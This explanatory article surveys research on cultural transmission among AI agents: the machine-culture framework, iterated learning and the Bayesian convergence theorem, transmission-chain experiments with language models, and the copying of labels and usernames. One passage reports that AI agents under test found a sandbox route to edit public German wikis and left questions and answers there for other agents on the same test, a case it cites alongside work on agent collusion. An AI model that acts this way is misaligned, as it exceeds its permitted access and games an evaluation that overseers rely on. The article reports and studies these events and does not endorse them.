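# Cultural transmission among artificial agents and its relation to human-generated data

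## What it means for machines to have and transmit culture

Cultural transmission is the passing of information between individuals through social learning, such as imitation, teaching or reading. Most research on it concerns people and other animals. AI models now also pick up words, methods and habits from one another by reading each other's messages, opening files that other models left behind, and training on data that earlier models produced. Researchers who study this borrow most of their terms from cultural evolution theory, which treats a culture as a stock of information that changes over time.

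*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that can affect behaviour and that an individual acquires from others by social learning. It takes this definition from work on human evolution and applies it to machines. The paper counts learning as social when it depends on observing another individual or that individual's products, such as a written page. An AI model that picks up a word from a page has therefore learned socially, even if the writer no longer exists. The definition requires neither consciousness nor a wish to teach. It also implies that a model that learns from human writing has already received culture from people before it interacts with any other machine.

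### A label on a wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing made thousands of edits to a few small German wikis. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps, using tools and sometimes stored memory. Each of these agents worked on a timed series of questions about public statistics inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The agents found that the wikis accepted edits from inside the sandbox, and they left questions and answers there for other agents on the same task. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia analysed the full record in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026).

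The agents needed a short name for the fourth question of a task. Some wrote "R4" and others wrote "#4". Both labels first appeared on the wiki, and later agents reused them. This example includes variation and transmission, which are most of what cultural evolution requires in theory.

- **Variation** is the existence of competing forms. R4 and #4 are two cultural variants, where a variant can be a word, a habit, a belief or a method.
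- **Transmission** is the step from one individual to the next. An agent opens a page on which earlier agents wrote #4, and then writes #4 itself.
- **Selection** occurs when learners adopt some variants more readily than others, so that those variants become more common. If agents had favoured R4 because it was easier to search for, that would have been selection.

Agents on the real wiki showed little sign of such a preference. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents used a label roughly in proportion to its share on the page they were shown, and a model that treated no label as better than another reproduced the pattern. Theorists call this neutral copying and the resulting chance changes drift, which can make a variant dominant even if it was not selected for anything.

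The label "R4" is a good test of copying because an agent would seldom write it unprompted. An agent that saw only "#4" on a page wrote "R4" 5% of the time. Typographic habits appeared unprompted more often. An agent that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time, presumably because the underlying model tends to write that way. So two agents may both write "CONFIRMED" because they had the same training, without either copying the other.

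Scholars have long disputed whether culture evolves in Darwin's sense. *Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework for Cultural Evolution* (2018) argues that it does not, because natural selection explains how populations change when variants arise at random, and people do not generate ideas at random. The more a bias shapes new variants, the more their distribution reflects that bias rather than selection. This objection is a serious one for language models, because training gives them strong tendencies (a learner's prior) before they see any particular page. Brinkmann and colleagues make a weaker claim that the objection does not refute. They acknowledge that scholars disagree about how far to take the analogy with genes, and they use variation, transmission and selection as three headings for studying how machines influence culture.

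### The machine culture framework

*Machine culture* is an essay with a research agenda, and it gave the field its name and its basic scheme of variation, transmission and selection. Brinkmann and colleagues define machine culture as culture that machines generate or mediate. Their main example of machine-made variation is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played its move 37 in the second game. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Their example of transmission is chatbots, which pass on what people have written, and their example of selection is recommender systems, which influence what people see and whom they follow. People also select among machines by choosing which to use and by rating their answers.

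Most of the essay is about how machines affect human culture. It covers machines that learn from other machines more briefly, though its authors thought it inevitable that future models would train on a mixture of human and machine content. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the essay's scheme and proposes studying human feedback during training as a form of cultural selection acting on AI.

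Farrell and colleagues offer a competing view in a 2025 argument that *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises. They class large models with print, writing, bureaucracies and markets as technologies of culture and society. On that view, a model is mainly a means by which people reach what other people have made. This agrees with the framework of Brinkmann and colleagues about a chatbot that explains a recipe, but the two differ when agents coin something and other agents pick it up, which no printing press does. The wiki labels fit the Brinkmann framework better here, although people also use abbreviations like R4.

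The idea that artificial agents can build up a shared stock of information is older than language models. *Meme and Variations* (Gabora, 1995) simulated a society of simple agents that altered existing ideas and imitated the ideas of other agents. In the same decade, Luc Steels and others worked with robots and software agents that invented words for objects and came to share them through naming games, in which pairs of agents repeatedly try to name the same thing.

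### What a language model learns, and when

A language model is a large network of simple processing units. What it learns is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In the first, pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous number of examples, much of it text from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months.

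Post-training then refines the model. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, reward answers that human raters prefer, or reward answers that a program verifies as correct, as in mathematics and coding. After that, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer trains the model again, and conversations do not change them.

A conversation changes the context, which is the text a model can read while it produces an output. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes context as a limited resource because a model recalls details less accurately as the text grows longer. Once a run ends, the context is lost unless something has saved it.

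The same guide defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The tools may include a web browser, a command line or a folder of files. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines agents by their perception, planning, memory and execution. Memory matters most for culture because it lets an agent retrieve information that is no longer in its context.

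All this makes it less obvious what counts as an individual. Thousands of agents can run on identical weights and differ only in what they have read. On the wiki, the natural unit was a single run, which lasted an hour or two and left its successors only what it had written down. Even single runs are hard to identify in the record, because a run could change its username and several runs could use the same one.

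### Three routes from machine to machine

Agents can transmit culture most quickly through text read in context, because an agent can use another's message as soon as it reads it, without any training. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave five copies of one model a set of hidden mathematical functions to predict. The prompt mentioned a shared message board, but it did not ask the agents to use the board or tell them that other agents existed. When all five had the same functions and few test points, copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, while GPT-6 Luna and three of Anthropic's models posted none. Google's Argon 4 gained most from the board, with its average score rising from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect.

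This route transmits whatever the text contains, whether wording, data or a method. The content lasts as long as the text stays in the agent's context. Anyone who can write to a place the agent reads can change it, and so can the software that manages the context. For example, when a context fills up, the software commonly has the model summarise it and start afresh from the summary. Anthropic warns that an aggressive summary can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later.

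**Records that outlast the agent** carry information between agents that never run at the same time. The wiki worked this way. Its agents were typically active for two hours, but a page lasted about fifteen days before the moderator deleted it. Agents don't need to know that they share a record. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a store for short notes and presented it to each as its own scratch space. Two of the agents held complementary halves of a calculation. They succeeded together only through the store, although no prompt mentioned other agents.

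A record keeps its text unchanged until someone edits or deletes it, and the information in it can outlast the record. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) ran groups of three agents that kept no context between turns and shared a text store that steadily decayed. The agents developed ways of managing the store, and by reading and rewriting the material they produced, they kept it coherent for longer than the decay alone would have allowed.

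Anyone could alter a record on the wiki, but commercial systems have stricter permissions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory files that several agents can share, some of them read-only, with a log of which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can restore earlier versions or remove content. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a scheduled process called "dreaming" that looks for patterns in past sessions and reorganises the stored memories, with or without a person's approval. An agent may therefore read a note that has changed since it was first written.

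**Training on model outputs** is the slowest route of cultural transmission between models and has the widest reach. Sometimes developers use it deliberately, as in distillation, where they train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. It also happens unplanned, when models train on AI-generated text from the public web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than 5 million web pages and corrected for errors in AI-text detection. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. They conclude that earlier models increasingly shape the conventions and style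 of newer ones.

That conclusion is plausible, but the 24% figure does not measure it. A page counts even if a person wrote it and a model only revised it, and developers filter and reweight web text before training on it. The estimate also varies across the web, from 11.6% of pages on the most central sites to 27.5% on the least connected ones.

Training mostly copies tendencies that recur across many examples, so a phrase that appears on a million pages is much more likely to be learned than a label from one wiki. What a model learns lasts as long as anyone runs it, and longer if its outputs help train another model. Developers have the most control over what a model learns because they choose the training data and can retrain the model later. Outsiders can add text to the web and hope that a developer collects it. Repeated training on machine-generated text can reduce the variety or quality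 of a model's outputs, an effect known as model collapse.

The routes of transmission can connect. An agent reads the label #4 in context and records it on a wiki page. The wiki's moderator deleted almost all the pages, but four researchers recovered them and published the whole collection online. If a developer's crawler gathers that collection, the label could enter the training data of models that never had access to the wiki.

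### Selection without a chooser

People often describe agents as "deciding" what to pass on, as shorthand for a process that selects some information and drops the rest. For example, a summary may leave out a detail, later agents may never open a certain file, human raters may prefer one style of answer, or a data filter may discard a website. Each changes what the next learner receives, without requiring any agent to consider what its successors ought to know.

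Human language also changes without anyone choosing the outcome. *Technohybridism* draws on the linguist Rudi Keller, who described this as an invisible-hand process in which people speak for their own immediate purposes and change the language without intending to. Similarly, the wiki agents left notes to help with a test, and the notes standardised the vocabulary page by page, though nobody had given the agents that task. Deliberate choice does occur in these systems, for instance when a developer approves a change to an agent's memory, but it has to be shown case by case, since a variant's survival is not evidence that anyone chose it.

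### Different from each other, or different from people

How much machine populations differ from one another is a separate question from how much they differ from people. Suppose that half of all people would write R4 and half would write #4, and that there are two equally large groups of agents. If the first group writes R4 90% of the time and the second group 10% of the time, the groups differ sharply, yet the agents as a whole match people exactly. If both groups always write R4, they are identical to each other but far from people.

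Divergence here means growth over time in the second kind of difference, the measured gap between machine and human cultural variants. Showing it requires a human baseline, a measure that applies to both machine and human variants, and observations from at least two dates. The wiki record is good evidence on the first question, because its pages were consistent within themselves and differed from one another. It leaves the second question open because it has no human baseline for the labels. De Marzo and colleagues found that fashions in the agents' usernames fit the same copying model as fashions in human first names, but this similarity is only in how variants spread and is not evidence about what the variants are.

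Much of the discussion conflates how much machines differ from one another with how much they differ from people. Brinkmann and colleagues worry about a world with a few uniform models and also about a "Tower of Babel" of personalised ones. Both worries concern variety among machines, and in either case the machines could differ from people a little or a lot. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) directly addresses the difference from people, stating that AI systems develop cultural trajectories that "may diverge from human cultural patterns". The "may" is appropriate, since machines could develop their own cultural trajectories and still stay close to human ones.

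Human culture also changes, which complicates measuring the gap between it and machine culture. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) reports an experiment with 30 populations, each with five generations of eight members. In half of the populations, three members of the first generation were machines. Strategies that people seldom found alone, but could easily learn, spread from the machines and persisted among the human generations that followed. In such cases the gap shrinks because people have changed, so its size alone does not show how much the machines contributed.

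## What survives when each learner learns from the last

Each human generation in that experiment learned from the one before. The simplest version of this design is the transmission chain. One person receives some material, such as a story, and reproduces it. Each later person sees only the previous person's reproduction and reproduces that, as in the game of telephone. Frederic Bartlett used such chains in 1932 to study memory, recording what people left out of a story or picture and what they added.

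Transmission chains are one case of iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner. Language is the usual example. Children infer a grammar from the limited number of sentences they hear, and later produce the sentences from which their own children learn. In the early 2000s the linguist Simon Kirby modelled this process on computers. One explanation from such work is that the limited number of sentences acts as a bottleneck. A rule that covers many sentences is passed on more reliably than a list of exceptions, so languages could become more regular without anyone intending it.

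Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, showed that a chain of learners can have a predictable outcome even without a bottleneck. Under certain conditions, what survives depends only on the learners' prior expectations.

### The convergence theorem

The learners in this model reason by Bayes' rule. Each has a set of hypotheses, such as possible languages, and a prior that gives every hypothesis h a probability P(h) before any data arrive. A low prior means that the learner needs more evidence before adopting that hypothesis. After observing data d, the learner computes a posterior probability for each hypothesis:

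P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here P(d | h) is the probability of the data if h is correct, and P(d) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The learner then picks one hypothesis at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior, and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

As the chain grows longer, the probability that a learner holds h approaches P(h), whatever data the first learner saw. Giving each learner more data slows this convergence but does not change the limit.

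To see why, suppose that the learners of one generation, taken across many chains, already hold the hypotheses in proportion to the prior. The data they produce then occur with probability P(d), exactly as the next learners expect. The next learners' posteriors therefore average out to the prior, and the proportions stay the same from one generation to the next. By a standard result about random processes, the distribution of hypotheses approaches the prior from any start. Griffiths and Kalish also explain this intuitively, noting that the first data are a single piece of information, whereas the prior acts again at every generation.

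The theorem requires that:

- all learners have the same prior, produce data in the same way, and know how often the data are wrong;
- each learner sees only what the previous learner produced, with no other evidence about the world;
- learners draw from the posterior and do not simply take the likeliest hypothesis;
- the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. If speakers never make errors and two languages have nothing in common, the chain keeps its first language forever.

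### An example with two languages

Suppose two languages, A and B, have priors of 0.6 and 0.4. Each learner hears one word from the previous speaker. The word belongs to the speaker's language 90% of the time and to the other language 10%.

A learner who hears an A word gives A a posterior of (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), or 0.93. A learner who hears a B word gives A a posterior of (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 0.14.

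Suppose many chains start with a speaker who uses B. One first-generation learner in ten hears an A word by mistake, and the other nine hear a B word. The share of these learners who adopt A is 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.14, or 0.22. Likewise, a learner whose predecessor spoke A adopts A with probability 0.85. Repeating the calculation gives shares of 0.22, 0.36 and 0.45 in the first three generations, and the share tends to 0.6. Each generation closes about 37% of the remaining gap to that limit, so after ten generations the share is 0.59.

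The 0.6 is a share across many chains. A single chain never stops switching between the languages, and it spends about 60% of its time in A.

By contrast, learners who always choose the likeliest hypothesis adopt the language of the word they hear when the error rate is 10%. A learner who hears a B word, for example, chooses B because the probability of A is then only 0.14. Mistakes are equally common in both directions, so the share of A tends to 0.5 and the prior has no effect. Griffiths and Kalish found the same outcome for any prior on A between 0.5 and 0.9.

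At a 45% error rate, a single word is weak evidence. Even after a B word, the posterior probability of A is (0.45 × 0.6) / (0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.4), or 0.55. Every learner therefore chooses A from the first generation onwards.

The last row of this table adds a case in which half of the words belong to both languages and so carry no information.

| What learners hear | Long-run share of A if learners sample | Long-run share of A if learners choose the likeliest |
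|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong 45% of the time | 60% | 100% |
| Half of words shared, the rest wrong 10% of the time | 60% | 92% |

Among learners who choose the most likely hypothesis, a mild preference can disappear or become universal, depending on how clear the evidence is. This matters for language models because it is uncertain which kind of learner they resemble.

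In at least one task, people do roughly what the theorem predicts. In *Iterated Learning* (2007), Kalish and colleagues had chains of participants learn a relation between two quantities, each participant learning from the one before. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), participants converged on a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever relation the chain started with.

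### Which parts of a story a model keeps

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested ChatGPT for content biases, which are tendencies to keep or pass on some kinds of content over others. They took material from five experiments in which psychologists had passed text along chains of people, and passed it along chains of ChatGPT (January 2023 version) instead. They asked the model to summarise a story and make it shorter, then to do the same with its own summary, and then once more with the new summary. Each experiment had five chains of three steps.

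ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had. Social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, had an advantage of about 32 percentage points over details such as the weather. In statements about consumer products, warnings of possible harm had an advantage of about 52 points. Negative events had a smaller advantage over positive ones (12 points), as did details that fit gender stereotypes over those that did not (6 points). Ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, mostly turned negative.

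ChatGPT did not match people completely. In the human chains, gossip survived no better than other social information, but ChatGPT preferred gossip. People also kept more stereotype-breaking details than stereotypical ones in the early steps and lost them later, whereas ChatGPT favoured stereotypical details from the first step.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the biases to the training text. People notice and repeat threats and gossip, plausibly for evolutionary reasons, so human writing contains a great deal of both, and a model trained on it acquires the same preference. The experiment did not test this explanation directly, because the researchers could not vary ChatGPT's training data. It also shows more about summarising than about transmission chains, because most of the change happened in the first step and the summaries stayed fairly stable afterwards.

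### Attractors

Later steps matter more when chains are longer and instructions are less restrictive. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. Each chain began with one of 20 human-written texts and used one of three instructions throughout. The model was told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, or to continue it. The researchers ran each combination five times and measured the toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length of every text.

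They were looking for attractors. An attractor is a form towards which repeated transmission tends to pull its material, wherever the material starts. For each property, they fitted a straight line that relates its value at the end of a chain to its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope s is 0, every chain ends at the same value and the attractor is at full strength. As s approaches 1, the starting text matters more and the attractor weakens. Its strength is 1 − s, and its position is I / (1 − s). In the two-language example, the share of A follows the same kind of rule from one generation to the next, with I = 0.22 and s = 0.63, so its attractor is at the prior of 0.6.

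Attraction depended heavily on the instruction. It was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it, probably because having to preserve the text's meaning leaves less room for a model's own tendencies. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, also strengthened attraction, but only in the two more constrained tasks, rephrasing and taking inspiration.

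Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties, and it fell quickly to almost zero. The position of an attractor often depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer.

The result of a single step was a poor predictor of the result at the end of a chain. Reading difficulty hardly changed after one step but dramatically over many. When models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was at first less toxic than that of the smaller Llama 3, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. In the ChatGPT experiment, summarising reached its end state sooner than continuing a story, probably because summarising only removes content, while continuing adds some at each step.

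Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every condition, but their method counts any slope between −1 and 1 as an attractor, even one that implies a very weak pull. The straight line they fit also describes the data badly when outcomes split, as they did with both Llama 3 models, where the positivity of texts gathered around two values instead of one. The comparisons of attractor strength between tasks are better evidence, and they held up when the researchers reworded the instructions and used 100 starting texts.

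They also compared two models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moved the attractors towards shorter and more difficult texts and strengthened the pull towards low toxicity. A chain's attractors therefore reflect the work of developers and raters as well as the human writing used in pre-training.

### A newer model over a hundred steps

Those experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran a similar experiment with Gemini 3.0 Flash, using 100 chains per condition and 100 steps per chain. They gave each copy of the model the previous copy's text and told it to share the important parts with the next agent.

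Each chain began with an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. Of the 26 details tracked, an average of 8.8 survived to the end. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number levelled off at about nine. The name of the city always survived, but only 30% of chains kept the vote count. Hedges, such as the remark that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader did not restore any of the lost information.

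The clearest case of an attractor is how certain a text sounds. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions initially spanned 4.81 points on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 steps, they had converged from both ends toward a value of about 4.4 and spanned 0.60 points.

Emotion converged less neatly. The model made all five versions of a post about a new job less emotional, and the two that started out most emotional fell by more than three points on a seven-point scale. But the final scores ranged from 1.06 to 3.65, and the version that started in the middle finished well above the one that started just above it.

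This fits poorly with the negativity bias in ChatGPT's summaries three years earlier. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since one counted which events survived and the other rated emotional tone, and they used different texts. Still, the five human-like biases found in 2023 may not hold for current models.

Part of the loss also comes from the instruction. A model that must repeatedly share "the important parts" will shorten a text, and the library article shrank from 195 words to about 50. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of experiments with simulated societies, examined a rumour experiment with the opposite instruction, in which Liu and colleagues passed a message through 15 agents told to transmit it "as accurately as possible". The critique reran the chain without that instruction, and again with an instruction to be inaccurate, and concluded that the prompt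 produced the high fidelity in such chains. Neither result gives a natural rate of loss for language models. The convergence on moderate certainty is harder to attribute to the instruction to share "the important parts", which did not mention certainty and cannot by itself explain movement in both directions.

### How a mild preference takes over

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues analysed chains of learners who each choose the most probable hypothesis, and argued that language models behave in much this way when they learn from examples in their context. In their analysis, a long enough chain ends on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior, even if another hypothesis was almost as probable at the start.

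That result does not hold for every chain. In the two-language example, learners who choose the likeliest hypothesis end up evenly divided when the error rate is 10%. Griffiths and Kalish reached a weaker conclusion about such learners: outcomes cluster around the peak of the prior, with a scatter that depends on the noise. The experiments by Ren and colleagues are more persuasive than the general claim.

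In one experiment, the model had to work out which of five objects switched on a light. It inferred a rule from a few examples and then generated new ones. The next copy of the model saw only these new examples. The team used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral. Over generations, the model's probabilities concentrated on fewer and fewer of the 243 possible rules.

The team then biased the model by renaming one object "screen" and adding a sentence to the prompt about turning the screen off after the experiment. This made the model more inclined to write "screen: off" in its rules. They tried six strengths of this bias. When the examples gave only weak evidence against it, five of the six grew until the model was almost certain that the screen was off, but stronger evidence limited the bias.

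Checking the rules corrected only the errors that the check covered. Without any check, the final rules correctly explained between 4.8 and 6.4 of the eight original examples, depending on the model. When an outside program tested each proposed rule and the model revised it, the final rules explained between 6.5 and 7.7. However, the original examples were not enough to determine whether the screen was off, and feedback did not remove the preference for the planted answer, which remained in 80% to 100% of the final rules for three of the four models tested.

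A second experiment used language models' existing tendency to produce common words. The team asked for acronyms and counted how many were ordinary English words. When 4 of the 20 initial acronyms were ordinary words, the proportion rose from 20% to 94%. When 2 were, it rose from 10% to 44%. Passing on only the uncommon acronyms kept the proportion between 22% and 50%, depending on how the chain began.

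The pattern also appeared when training changed a model's weights. Ren and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama 2 on its own answers, using another model to select the more helpful ones, and the answers grew longer each round. The growth slowed when they instructed the selecting model to prefer concise answers.

### How far the theorem reaches

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains to find out what language models expect, for instance about proportions and everyday quantities, but acknowledges that neural networks are far from the ideal Bayesian learners in the theorem. This difference affects exactly where a chain ends up more than the direction in which it moves. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Ferdinand and colleagues found similar dynamics in learners that do not follow Bayes' rule, because imperfect learning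 followed by imperfect reproduction is enough to produce them.

Where a chain ends up depends on whether the model samples a hypothesis or always chooses the most likely one. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) develops a method to distinguish the two. Random variation in a model's wording is not enough to show that it samples, because a model can phrase the same conclusion in many ways. If the model always chooses the most likely hypothesis, the end of the chain does not match the prior, just as the 50% and the 100% in the table do not match a prior of 60%. Perez and colleagues avoid this problem by defining attractors from the texts alone, partly because they doubt that models have priors in the sense that people do.

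The theorem requires all learners to have the same prior. Copies of one language model with the same prompt come very close to meeting this requirement, so in this respect they fit the theorem better than people, who differ from one another. Models from different developers also differ.

Real transmission also includes evidence, feedback and competition, which a bare chain of learners lacks. Enough outside evidence can stop the drift. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) considers learners who each see a fixed amount of data and choose among n equally probable hypotheses. The chain stops learning anything new after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of n. The paper's remedy is to lengthen the training sessions as the chain goes on.

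The need to communicate is another form of feedback. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* describes experiments by Kirby and colleagues in which artificial languages degenerated when people only had to learn and reproduce them. When people also had to use them to communicate, the languages became structured and were both learnable and expressive.

Ideas within a single message can still compete for space. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed texts containing strong and weak arguments about housing and campus speech along chains, with strength ratings based on earlier research with people. At the end of the chain, 25% of the content of the strong arguments survived, compared with 14% for the weak ones. When each argument was passed on alone, the difference was small or absent. However, the chains did not compete with each other, and no reader could reject a bad version in favour of a better one.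 Agents that can compare the work of several predecessors, as on a shared page, have information that agents in a chain lack.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) lists recent experiments with chains of models, covering drifting text, cooperation and invented languages, and notes that none measured how well knowledge of a task survives when the true rules are known. Large changes to a set of working instructions leave someone worse off, even though a story can change as much without harm.

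### Why a human prior can still distort human culture

Convergence to a model's prior would not be harmless, even if the model had learned human habits perfectly. Although the prior comes largely from human text, the chain would not simply return to what people already write.

A long chain of learners can replace information about particular events with what the learners already expect. Suppose that 60% of town meetings end in agreement and that the learners have learned this proportion exactly. If reports of 100 meetings, 60 of which ended in agreement, each pass through a separate long chain of learners who sample their hypotheses, about 60 of the final reports will still describe agreement. But which ones do so is a matter of chance, and only about 52 reports will be correct about their own meeting. If the learners instead choose the most likely hypothesis and the evidence at each step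 is weak, all 100 reports will describe agreement.

The same applies to differences between groups of people. If one community uses a word 90% of the time and another of the same size uses it 30%, a model trained on both may expect it 60% of the time. Long chains would then move both communities' texts to 60%, which matches neither community. The sweetener texts changed in a similar way. Their final level of certainty was close to the middle of the original range, and most of the variety disappeared.

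Human text is also a biased sample of human life. If people write more about threats and gossip than their importance warrants, a model that favours such content adds to that bias. Fine-tuning then adds the preferences of a much smaller group of people. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) concludes that repeated generation slowly optimises content for models' preferences rather than humans'.

People distort stories too, so the fair comparison is with a chain of people given the same task. Acerbi and Stubbersfield could make roughly that comparison because their stories came from human experiments. Ghafouri and Ferrara ran no human chains, so they relied on earlier literature for evidence that models behave differently from people. They did show human readers the original texts and the final versions. The readers found the machine-transmitted versions more credible and more polished but remembered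 fewer facts from them.

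## How agents copy what is in front of them

A learner in a transmission chain sees the work of one predecessor, but the agents on the German wikis could see the work of many. The server logs record each edit and the page's previous text, so researchers can compare what an agent wrote with what it could have read. Such data are rare even for people. De Marzo and colleagues used them to measure how closely the agents' choices followed those they could already see.

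### The population

Each run of the test consisted of five or six variations of one question, usually with a pause of ten to ninety minutes after each answer. Several runs of the same task overlapped, so an agent on its fourth question could leave notes that helped an agent on its second.

The record holds 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames, excluding three accounts flagged as human. Many of these agents were not taking the test. On the evening of 18 June, for example, a swarm of agents posted links to a government data set under 753 usernames. The main analysis covers only usernames under which an agent wrote at least once on a page about a test task. This leaves 1,201 usernames and 5,929 edits, almost all from 16 to 22 June.

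The agents made an average of five edits under each name, over about two hours. When they stopped on 22 June, only 292 of 4,024 pages were missing, because the moderator did most of his deleting later.

A newcomer could look in two places: the page it was about to edit and the wiki's list of recent edits, newest first, which De Marzo and colleagues call the feed. The wiki had no directory, and 88% of pages had no links from other pages, so an agent found a page through the feed or guessed its name.

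### Three choices

An agent had to choose where to write, what to call itself and how to word its message.

About a third of the agents, counted by name, made their first task edit on a new page, and the rest added to an existing one. When agents added to a page they had not used before, that page appeared in the last 100 lines of the feed 89% of the time. They were more likely to choose a page the larger its share of those lines. The fitted slope was 0.87, where 1 would mean exact proportion. Agents chose a page that filled 20 of the 100 lines roughly one time in five.

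Pages with many recent edits also tend to be pages that many agents have used, so De Marzo and colleagues separated the two effects. Agents followed recent activity rather than past success. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, they chose those with ten lines in the feed about eight times as often as those with one. Past writers mattered much less among pages with similar numbers of lines. A page with a few past writers had about 2.3 times the appeal of a page with hardly any, but going from a few to fifty added nothing.

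Recency alone can still bring many agents to the same page, because every edit puts that page back at the top of the feed. In a simulation, agents started a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a random line from the feed. Of the simulated pages, 2.8% had edits under at least 20 names, compared with 3.1% of the real ones.

Agents chose their own usernames on the wiki, and nothing in the test suggested one. They joined capitalised pieces into names such as "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces but only 256 different ones. "Open" appears in 432 names and "Scout" in 138. If a fifth of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it. The thirty names before those had little further influence. The names on the page where a newcomer first wrote predicted its choice better than the names in the feed.

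De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 wording conventions, each with two competing forms. Two were terms coined on the wiki ("R4" or "#4" for the fourth question, and "task clock" or "scaffold"). Seven were pairs of near-synonyms, such as "relay" and "bridge", and eight were habits of style, such as writing "1,234" or "1234". They compared the form first used under each name with the share of that form already on the page. The slope was 0.94 for the coined terms, 0.79 for the near-synonyms and 0.86 for the habits of style.

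The shared vocabulary was hard for an outsider to guess. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, searched the same record for ordinary words about communication, such as "message" and "reply", and found matches in only 33 of 13,692 revisions. Inspecting the text revealed "relay" in 2,868 revisions and labels from R1 to R5 in 3,058.

When the page and the feed favoured opposite forms, agents used the page's form 72% of the time (348 cases, 95% confidence interval 67% to 77%). When the page conflicted with an agent's own earlier wording, the agent used the page's form 77% of the time for near-synonyms and about half the time for the other two kinds. Because agents preferred the page's form, different parts of the wiki developed different conventions.

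### Neutral copying and first names

If three of ten visible labels are R4, a neutral copier writes R4 with probability 0.3. On average the shares do not change, but in a closed population drift eventually leaves only one variant. Each variant's chance of being the one left equals its current share. Real populations also invent new variants, which replace those that die out.

De Marzo and colleagues simulated the usernames by having each newcomer assemble a name from three pieces. The newcomer copied each piece from one of the last thirty names with a probability of 93% and invented it with a probability of 7%. The simulation produced 252 different pieces, compared with 256 in the record, and the most popular piece appeared in 477 names, compared with 432 in the record.

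The researchers chose the 7% rate to reproduce these two figures, so the matches are weaker evidence than they appear. The first figure also follows almost directly from the rate, since 7% of 3 × 1,201 pieces is 252. With the same single setting, the simulation also reproduced the whole distribution of common and rare pieces, which is a harder test.

Human first names are the best-known parallel. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* (Billiard and Alvergne, 2017) traces the mathematics to Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who in 1981 adapted a model of chance in genetics to culture. Archaeologists later applied such models to pottery decoration, and anthropologists applied them to song charts, dog breeds and baby names. In 2003 Matthew Hahn and Alexander Bentley showed that copying with a little innovation could account for how many names are common and how many are rare.

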